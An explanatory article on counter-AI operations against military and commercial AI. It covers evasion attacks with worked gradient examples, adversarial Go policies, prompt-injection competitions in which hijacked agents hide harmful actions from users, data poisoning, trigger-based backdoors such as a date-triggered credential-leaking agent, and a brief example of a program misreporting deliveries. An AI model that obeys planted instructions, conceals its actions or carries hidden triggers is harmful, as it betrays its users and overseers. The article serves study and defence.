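# Counter-AI operations: AI failures caused on purpose by an adversary, and what they mean for loss of control

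## What counter-AI operations are and what they are feared to cause

A counter-AI operation is an action meant to learn about, deceive, corrupt, disable or take over another party's artificial intelligence (AI) system. Armed forces now use AI to sort images, summarize reports and recommend targets, and they assume opponents will try to make those systems fail.

An invented example shows the simplest kind of counter-AI operation. An army flies drones over a border region, and an image-recognition program marks military vehicles in the video for an analyst. The opponent has obtained a similar program and found by testing it that a certain painted pattern makes it label trucks as farm machinery. The opponent paints the pattern on forty trucks and drives them to the front in daylight. The program runs as usual, and nobody has broken into a computer. The analyst sees no warning, so the army does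 not learn of the convoy until it arrives.

Such a mistake is an induced failure, an AI failure that an adversary causes on purpose. The same program might also misidentify trucks as tractors because of fog, or because its developers trained it on too few pictures of trucks. These errors look alike on the analyst's screen, but an opponent with the right paint can decide when the error occurs and which vehicles it hides.

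### The definition in US law

The U.S. Congress defined "counter-artificial intelligence" in section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), part of that year's defence authorization act. The term means "techniques or procedures to extract information about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system, or "to learn how to manipulate" one, in order to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or of an "adjacent system".

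Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. An opponent subverts confidentiality by obtaining something secret, such as a model's training data. A system loses integrity when someone tampers with its data or workings so that its owner can no longer rely on its outputs, and it loses availability if it isn't working when its owner needs it. The term "adjacent system" extends the definition to anything connected to the AI, such as a database or a weapon.

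Read literally, the statutory definition is narrower than the term suggests. It covers extracting information and learning how to manipulate a system, but includes the manipulation itself only as the purpose of those activities. In the convoy example, the opponent's trials with the similar program clearly meet the definition, while painting the trucks arguably does not. This does little harm in a law about defensive guidance, but the attack is also part of the danger, so the wider definition given at the outset is more useful. The statute also does not limit who can conduct counter-AI, so a criminal gang can do it as well as a state. A tester hired by the system's owner may run the same probes, but this is not counter-AI because the tester does not aim to subvert the system.

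The act's wording also appears in an earlier Senate bill on tracking AI security incidents, S. 4230, in the copy kept by GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. In section 6504, Congress told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within 90 days and have it write guidance against counter-AI techniques. The agency had announced such a centre more than a year earlier, as Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported.

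Congress widened the centre's task in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text of the amendment. The NSA must also write guidance on protecting advanced AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries" and identify the points in the supply chain where access would let an adversary compromise a system. The amendment does not change the definition of counter-AI.

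An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US federal usage, and the centre's website is now titled NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same systems as the statutory definition of AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) notes that existing laws keep the old term until Congress amends them.

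### What an operation can touch, and to what effect

In a 2023 speech reported by Breaking Defense, General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, described AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". This is a rough classification of attacks. Tampered data makes a system learn the wrong thing, a deceptive input makes it do the wrong thing, and theft makes it reveal what it should not. But it leaves out operations that switch a system off or target the people who use it. A fuller classification sorts operations by what the opponent acts on and what the opponent gains.

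| What the operation touches | What the opponent does | Likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shapes what a finished system receives: an input built to cause an error (evasion attack), false sensor signals (spoofing), or planted text that an AI agent obeys (instruction injection) | Deception; takeover of an agent; theft through an agent |
| Training data | Tampers with the data from which a model learns or on which it draws (poisoning), sometimes to plant hidden behaviour that a trigger brings out (a backdoor) | Deception; denial; takeover on cue |
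| The model | Copies it, reconstructs it from its answers, or alters the stored file | Theft; afterwards any of the others |
| Computing hardware | Destroys or tampers with chips, data centres, power or communication links | Denial; theft |
| Human users | Gives them false grounds to trust the system, or to stop trusting it | Deception; denial |

Theft of information often comes first because it makes the other attacks easier. With a copy of a model, an opponent can try out tricks in private until one works. Denial means that the owner cannot use the system, either because it is down or because its outputs are too poor to act on. An outage is usually obvious, but deception works only while the victim does not notice it. The owner still controls the system but acts on its false outputs. In a takeover, the opponent makes the system do what the opponent wants, as when an AI agent with access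 to files sends them to an outsider. One operation can have several of these effects, and this example involves both takeover and theft.

The row on human users does not fit neatly with the statute. A rumour of a hidden flaw may lead a commander to stop using a sound targeting system. This reduces the system's availability, though nobody has altered its code or needed to learn much about it.

Counter-AI operations are distinct from using AI to attack. A state that has an AI write malicious software against a power station uses the AI as a tool, and the power station may contain no AI at all. The two activities overlap when one AI helps to find another's weaknesses. Counter-AI operations also differ from measures against an AI that has gone out of control, where the operator is trying to control its own system and the failure may not have involved a rival. Both can use the same methods. For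 example, cutting the power to a data centre stops a runaway program as well as a rival's healthy one. Whether the act is a counter-AI operation depends on whose system it is and why someone wants to stop it.

### What there is to attack in 2026

Much of the military AI now in service consists of decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends assessments or actions to a human commander or analyst. The human makes the decision, but bases it largely on what the software shows.

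The US Maven Smart System is a very large example. Palantir develops it, and it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition algorithms draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends a weapon for each target. NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

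Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures come from officials who promote the system, and the strike count doesn't show how often Maven labelled targets correctly.

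The pace of AI-assisted targeting affects whether a human can catch an induced error. According to Tom's Hardware, a US intelligence chief said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. These figures come from different settings, but combining them gives a sense of scale. If 20 people split the work of checking 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

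Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters story, Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Human approval protects better against induced false detections than against induced misses. If an opponent gets the system to mark a bus as a missile launcher, a reviewer can look at the picture and refuse. But the reviewer has nothing to refuse when the system has been made to overlook a launcher, because no box appears. The convoy in the invented example passes for this reason.

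*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about six million pages of text a day as well as images. No staff could read that much, so an opponent's document may reach the software without anyone having read it. Opponents also have a growing number of ways in. Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command may use Maven over any network its people are authorised to use. Previously, only certain commands could use it, and only over a secret network. Maven has also used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Newsmax mentions this as a possible complication because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the model's safety restrictions. Regardless of that dispute, a military system that contains an outside company's model also depends on that company's security.

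GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Officials said that 1.7 million of some three million personnel had used it by September, about half a million of them almost daily (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, Stanley said it had up to two million users a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*), which is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million.

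Personnel have used the portal to build 100,000 agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. The Pentagon also plans to bring such models to its secret and top-secret networks. The current version checks its answers by default against stored Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry this could corrupt the data. Their concern is understandable because anyone can publish a web page, but the article describes no case in which this happened.

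### From a wrong label to a loss of control

A former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation described the wider fears in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. One example resembles the invented convoy: a pattern on enemy vehicles makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. Another concerns AI that supports intelligence analysis. An adversary who subtly manipulates it could make it miss a pattern or suggest a false conclusion, and the error could reach the highest levels of government. The author insists that such attacks are more than theory, but presents both military examples as hypothetical. The NSA goes further, stating that adversaries "are using and testing tools" against US systems, but it cites no incident. An intelligence agency may have good reasons to keep incidents secret, but outsiders then can't verify its claim.

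A more serious fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that nobody can reliably direct, constrain or stop. The misread convoy is not an example, because the army can switch its program off at any time. An agent that keeps acting across many computers after its operators have tried to stop it would be much closer to loss of control.

Discussions of loss of control often start from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or operators intend. Misalignment can arise without an adversary. For example, a supply program that developers reward for reported deliveries may start reporting deliveries it hasn't made.

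Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or operators intend. Critics say it assumes a benign environment, in which no outside party is trying to make the system fail. If they are right, a system could pass every test of its intentions and still be easy for an opponent to turn against its operators.

Another concern is that counter-AI operations could undermine strategic stability between states, a condition in which no state believes it would gain by striking first or escalating. A government that suspects an opponent of blinding its warning systems may fear that an attack is close and act before it knows whether the systems merely broke down. A single induced failure, or an accident that looks like one, could then cause harm far beyond the system that failed.

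How does the risk of losing control of an AI system change when an adversary can trigger the failure and choose when it happens? Does alignment research underrate that risk by focusing on failures that happen without an adversary?

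## Deceiving an AI system while it is in use

An opponent can deceive a finished AI system without breaking into it, because the system needs outside input to do its job. The methods are evasion attacks, spoofing and instruction injection, and an opponent often probes the model for weaknesses first. Unlike poisoning, these methods don't change the model itself.

### Probing

Probing means giving a model, or a substitute for it, many inputs and recording the outputs.

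*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. The team at RAND, a US research organisation that advises the Pentagon, trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, where the attacker had an exact copy of the model, accuracy fell to 8%. In a black-box attack, the attacker had neither the training data nor the design, and so had to gather other pictures, guess at a design and train a substitute model. The guess was wrong, but pictures altered to fool the substitute still cut the real model's accuracy to 18%. Researchers say such an attack "transfers" from one model to another.

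In this test, secrecy gave the defender an advantage of ten percentage points and made more work for the attacker. Blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an opponent with a different camera, added only two points more. The test made attacks easy, because the pictures were 32 pixels across and the attacker could alter every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. They also tried a defence against theft, in which the owner splits the training data three ways, trains three models and keeps two in reserve in case an opponent steals the first. The defence backfired, as each model had learned from a third of the data and the black-box attack reduced their accuracy to between 10% and 12%.

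An opponent does not have to build a substitute for a model that anyone can rent or download. For example, an opponent can practise on the public versions of the models in the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal.

### Evasion

Training and evasion use the same calculation but hold different parts fixed. Write x for an input, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, y for the correct answer, and L(x, y) for the model's error. In training, developers adjust the model until L is small. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible without changing any number in x by more than a small limit ε, which keeps the change hard to notice.

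Trying every possible change would take far too long, so the attacker uses the gradient. For each input number, the gradient gives the rate g at which the error rises as that number rises. For small changes,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term is largest when δ has the same sign as g and the full size ε, so the attacker raises every number with a positive g by ε and lowers every number with a negative g by ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this method in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, and the RAND team used it in the experiment above. The formula is only approximate for a neural network, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

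The formula is exact for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.1, and labels a picture "truck" if the total score is above zero. One picture of a truck scores 5. The attacker changes every input by 0.01, raising those with negative weights and lowering those with positive weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10, to −5, so the model no longer labels the picture "truck".

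If a tester changes every input by the same 0.01 but picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n random steps is typically the size of one step times the square root of n, here 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the truck's score stays between 4.8 and 5.2 in about 95% of trials. Hiding the truck would take a change 50 times the typical size, and no tester could run enough trials to see one. A developer who tried a million noisy pictures would find no errors and might call the model robust, even though an opponent could make it fail every time with changes no larger than the noise.

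The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is a factor of 100 in this example and would be 1,000 with a million inputs, so a sharper camera doesn't help by itself. The attacker also doesn't need to change the whole picture. Changing 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs by 0.1 each also moves the score by 10. Adversarial patches work on this principle. They are stickers or painted areas with a conspicuous pattern that makes a model err about the scene around them.

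The attacker needs to know whether each weight is positive or negative. Someone who can see the model's scores can find this out by probing, which means changing one input at a time and watching whether the score goes up or down. Finding every sign in the example would take about 10,000 queries.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go was a good place to test whether highly skilled systems still have such weaknesses, because programs outplay the best humans at it by a wide margin. In this board game, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public.

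KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, and updated it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The second program could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the network's internal numbers. It started out playing randomly and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it began to win.

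The first result was a trick that worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. KataGo passed too early, the attacking program passed in turn, and the game ended with KataGo behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacking program won 99.9% of games this way. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

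The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a more durable attack. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions before each move, more than it needs to beat any human. When KataGo was allowed to examine ten million positions, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

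The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a strong player, learned its method from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo was vulnerable despite its strength because training had rewarded good results against one opponent, itself. If large rings of stones seldom decide such games, training barely penalizes misjudging them. Training improves average performance over the situations that usually arise, but an attacker can choose an unusual one. KataGo's output also gave little warning. In games it went on to lose, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

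KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attack almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the new KataGo, which brought its win rate back up to 47% with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a larger test of three defences, training attacking programs specifically against each one.

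| Defence | What the defender changed | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | Added hand-picked positions from known attacks (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% with 65,536 positions examined per move |
| Repeated attack and defence | Trained KataGo against nine successive attacking programs | 42% with 65,536 positions; 81% against another attacker with 512 positions, but 4% with 4,096 |
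| A different kind of network | Replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently | 78% with 65,536 positions |

The new attackers mostly found variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. Human players hardly notice the difference and defend against every variation equally well. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The attacker using this trick beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move. The attack used 6% as much computing as training that version did.

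The defences stopped known attacks with little computing and made new ones harder to find. In the nine-round contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe. They also argue that Go should be an easy case, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the defending program is already far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In either case, stopping a known attack does not show that a defence will stop an attacker who trains against it.

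### Spoofing

Spoofing makes the sensor data false, so even a perfect model would give a wrong answer. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the model misinterprets accurate data. Spoofing is older than AI, and includes transmitting fake navigation signals or radar echoes. Zhang and colleagues compare the present situation with the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment, and the side that was faster to notice and replace a defeated device had the advantage.

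Their main example is synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and works at night and through vegetation. An opponent who has a suitable transmitter and can accurately track the aircraft or satellite can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image. This fools human analysts as well as the software, so the opponent has little reason to use a pattern that would fool only the software.

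Defending against spoofing therefore takes a second source of information that the same transmitter can't reach, not just better image recognition. A camera can check for false radar echoes because they don't appear in its images, and radar can check what a camera detects because painted patterns don't fool it. RAND recommends combining several kinds of sensors for this reason, but it also describes a case in which the combination failed. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and laser ranging. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but an opponent who can make the sensors disagree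 might cause the same confusion on purpose. A simple majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, because two of the three failed to identify her correctly.

### Instruction injection

AI agents that use language models can be deceived in a different way. An agent receives both its user's request and the documents it is working on as text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. An opponent can exploit this by putting text that looks like an instruction in an email, a web page or a code comment. If the agent obeys, it acts with whatever access its user has given it. The opponent only has to get the text in front of the agent, which takes no gradients or special equipment.

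The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and passed on the user's login details.

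The factor of 12 is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the underlying rates. It could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%. The announcement also has a political purpose. The US commerce secretary declares in it that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and the US models in the comparison all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent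 to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

Every model failed at least once. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google, whose model did worst, is a US company that CAISI had left out of its DeepSeek comparison. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and, with only 13 models, could easily be chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

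Taken alone, the 0.5% figure understates how vulnerable the best model was, because it counts every failed attempt. An attacker who can practise in private doesn't have to try the failed attacks on the real target. When the researchers reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes across all models kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

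The figures may also be too high for ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover these things or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges, who could succeed more often. They also ran most models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In their only comparison of the two settings, 30% of the reused attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

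Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. An opponent who practices on the most resistant public model is therefore likely to find attacks that work on a weaker model whose details are secret. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a broad attack doesn't require a large team.

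Later tests suggest that newer agents are still vulnerable. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, planted instructions succeeded in 23.3% of cases against OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are per test case, so they can't be compared with the competition's rates per attempt. They also appear to rest on few cases. If there were 30, as in the study's other tests, the two agents differed by only two cases. Claude Code was safer but much less useful, completing 36.7% of its tasks under attack compared with 70% for Codex. Attacks through a file of standing instructions for the agent succeeded in 6.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and the model.

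Chinese models may be catching up on this measure. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and judged it "potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. These results can go out of date quickly because attackers keep inventing new texts. Gray Swan has therefore repeated its competition with current models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

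### RAND's test of what works in the field

Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the attacker's input reaches the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an army could use evasion attacks under realistic conditions and concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies.

The researchers imagined one side searching for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software sorts the data, and humans check anything it detects. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset. They then examined each type of sensor in turn.

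To test cameras, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed adversarial patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool. They printed the patches and put them on the Jeep and along its route. When they inserted the patches into images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. In the field, the patches caused errors at low altitude, such as making one model detect two objects instead of one Jeep. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer make out the pattern and the patches stopped working. Military aircraft may watch from 25,000 feet or more, and the researchers estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large to paint on a vehicle. If that is right, the drones would probably have spotted the painted trucks in the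 invented convoy, unless the drones flew low.

Zhang and colleagues add that even if a patch fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This calculation is weaker evidence than the Jeep test because it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next.

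A radar experiment simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57 to 32 on a standard scale of 0 to 100. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56, and in practice the bright spots would also attract attention. An experiment on intercepted speech compared a sophisticated attack with crude ways of degrading a recording, using software that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. The sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the sophisticated attack, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification.

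The study is a case against elaborate attacks, but it does not show that AI systems are hard to fool. In the speech tests, lowering the sampling rate by a tenth made the software much worse at its job, though a listener would not notice the change. An opponent who does this on purpose is still conducting a counter-AI operation, with simpler tools. The study also left out decoys, which aim to make a system report things that aren't there, and attacks delivered through a computer network.

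### How far the finding applies to agents that read text

Zhang and colleagues left out digital delivery because they reasoned that an opponent would first have to break into the other side's network to alter the data, and could then do worse things than confuse an image classifier. This omission matters most for language-model agents. An agent that reads web pages or incoming email fetches the opponent's text itself, so the opponent does not need to break in. Intelligence services are particularly exposed because their work includes collecting what opponents write.

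Distance and viewing angle, which made the patches on the Jeep fail, also don't affect a planted sentence, because the agent receives the text exactly as it was written.

The attacker's need for knowledge carries over better from the competition to military use. A planted instruction has to suit the agent's task and call for something the agent can do. Competition participants could see this information, while an opponent of a military agent on a secret network might know neither the user's request nor the agent's tools. Broad attacks like the one that worked in 21 scenarios reduce this need but don't remove it, because even their author knew the target action each time.

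RAND's point about cheaper alternatives also applies partly to hidden orders. If an opponent wants to mislead an analyst, a plausible false report may work better than a hidden order, since it can deceive the analyst as well as the software and looks less suspicious if someone finds it. Unlike camouflage and false reports, however, hidden orders offer control over what the agent does with its access to files, accounts and other programs. The usual alternative for gaining that control is a conventional break-in, and hidden orders may well be cheaper.

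Vulnerability to planted text is likely to be harder to repair than vulnerability to evasion attacks. RAND expected most evasion attacks to work only until the defender noticed them, because the defender could retrain the model on the example within hours or days, and a pattern the size of a football field is difficult to hide or repaint. Planted text is easy to reword, and a successful attack may leave no trace in the answer the user reads. The agent's log of its actions may contain the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

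The hijacking competition's method was closer to RAND's digital test than to RAND's Jeep test. A field trial comparable to the Jeep test would plant text where an agent might not come across it, and would not tell the attackers what the agent had been asked to do. Success rates would probably be well below those in the competition, mainly because many texts would go unread or would not fit the task. But the Jeep's patches failed because the camera could not see them from far enough away, and this problem would not arise for an agent that opens a document, because it reads all of the text exactly as written.

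## Corrupting an AI system before it is used

An adversary can tamper with the data, files or programs used to build an AI system, rather than deceive the finished system. The fault is then already there when the owner switches the system on.

### Where tampering can enter

An opponent can tamper with a language model during either of its two main stages of training or after a customer receives it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use far fewer, more carefully chosen examples to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The customer then connects the finished model to databases and other programs, which need regular updates.

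Anyone can add text to the web, but most of what people post there never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for a reader's comment. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers build training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put invented comments into saved copies of such pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality. For a page picked at random, the chance of success is therefore

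0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Most pages fail at the first step because they have no comment section, but an attacker can skip those. On the remaining pages, a poisoned comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would need to post some 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned documents included. Websites might block many of these comments, which Graf and colleagues did not test because they posted nothing on live sites. Other developers may also filter their training data more strictly.

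Some image collections have a different weakness because they contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Someone who buys an expired address on the list can change the picture that later developers receive. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures, for about $60.

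Many organisations download a finished model instead of training one, so they depend on everyone who handled the file before them. For *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that differed only in the date and in one extra action. The agent did its user's tasks normally, but when the system date was in 2026 it also sent login credentials to an outsider. A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such code as a familiar problem for malware scanners and hidden behaviour in the model itself as the harder problem.

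Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and an opponent can also poison that collection without changing the model. The survey that gives the $60 figure describes an attack of this kind that succeeded more than 90% of the time after the attacker added five documents per question.

Adversaries can also corrupt an AI system through a software update. In July 2025, an intruder used an access token with overly broad permissions to add text to the public source code of a code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. Amazon's release system automatically included the text in an official update. The text instructed an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete the user's cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Amazon withdrew the version and said in a security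 bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it had changed nothing on customers' systems. The intruder told 404 Media that the aim was to expose poor security.

The intruder planted an instruction that reached Amazon Q users through a channel they had good reason to trust. The intruder did not alter the model behind Amazon Q, so no test of the model could have found the problem.

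### How training hides a trigger

Some poisoning is easy to notice. If an adversary relabels trucks as farm machinery throughout a training set, the trained model will misread many trucks, and its developers will see this when they test it. A backdoor is harder to catch in testing because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes flipped labels, which lower a model's overall performance, from trigger patterns, which leave its accuracy on clean inputs intact.

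The linear model from the evasion example, which labels a picture "truck" if its score s is above zero, shows how this works. Add one more input, t, which is 1 if the vehicle has a small yellow mark and 0 if it doesn't, and give it a weight w that starts at zero. The score becomes

s + w × t

In ordinary training pictures t is 0, so w does not affect the score and training does not change it. The opponent secretly adds pictures of trucks with the yellow mark, labelled "farm machinery". These trucks score about 5, so the model's classification does not match the false label until w falls below −5. If training on each of these pictures lowers w by 0.1, a little over 50 pictures are enough. Ten million ordinary pictures would not undo this, because none of them has the mark.

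A test on ordinary pictures will not reveal the backdoor either, because the poisoned model gives the same score as a clean one when t is 0. A real neural network has no weight that responds only to the trigger, so the backdoor is less cleanly separated from the model's ordinary behavior, and ordinary training can gradually weaken the association.

A tester is unlikely to find a trigger by luck. Suppose the trigger is a specific two-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 2.5 billion possible sequences, so a tester who tries a million has a 0.04% chance of including the right one. The trigger can also be something ordinary that testers would not think to vary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year. An agent like the one in *SilentCall* would have passed every test run in 2025 with the correct date.

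### The 250-document study

Early experiments on poisoning during pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to poison more documents to reach that share. On that assumption, the largest models looked fairly safe.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption was wrong for a simple backdoor. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets),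 then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

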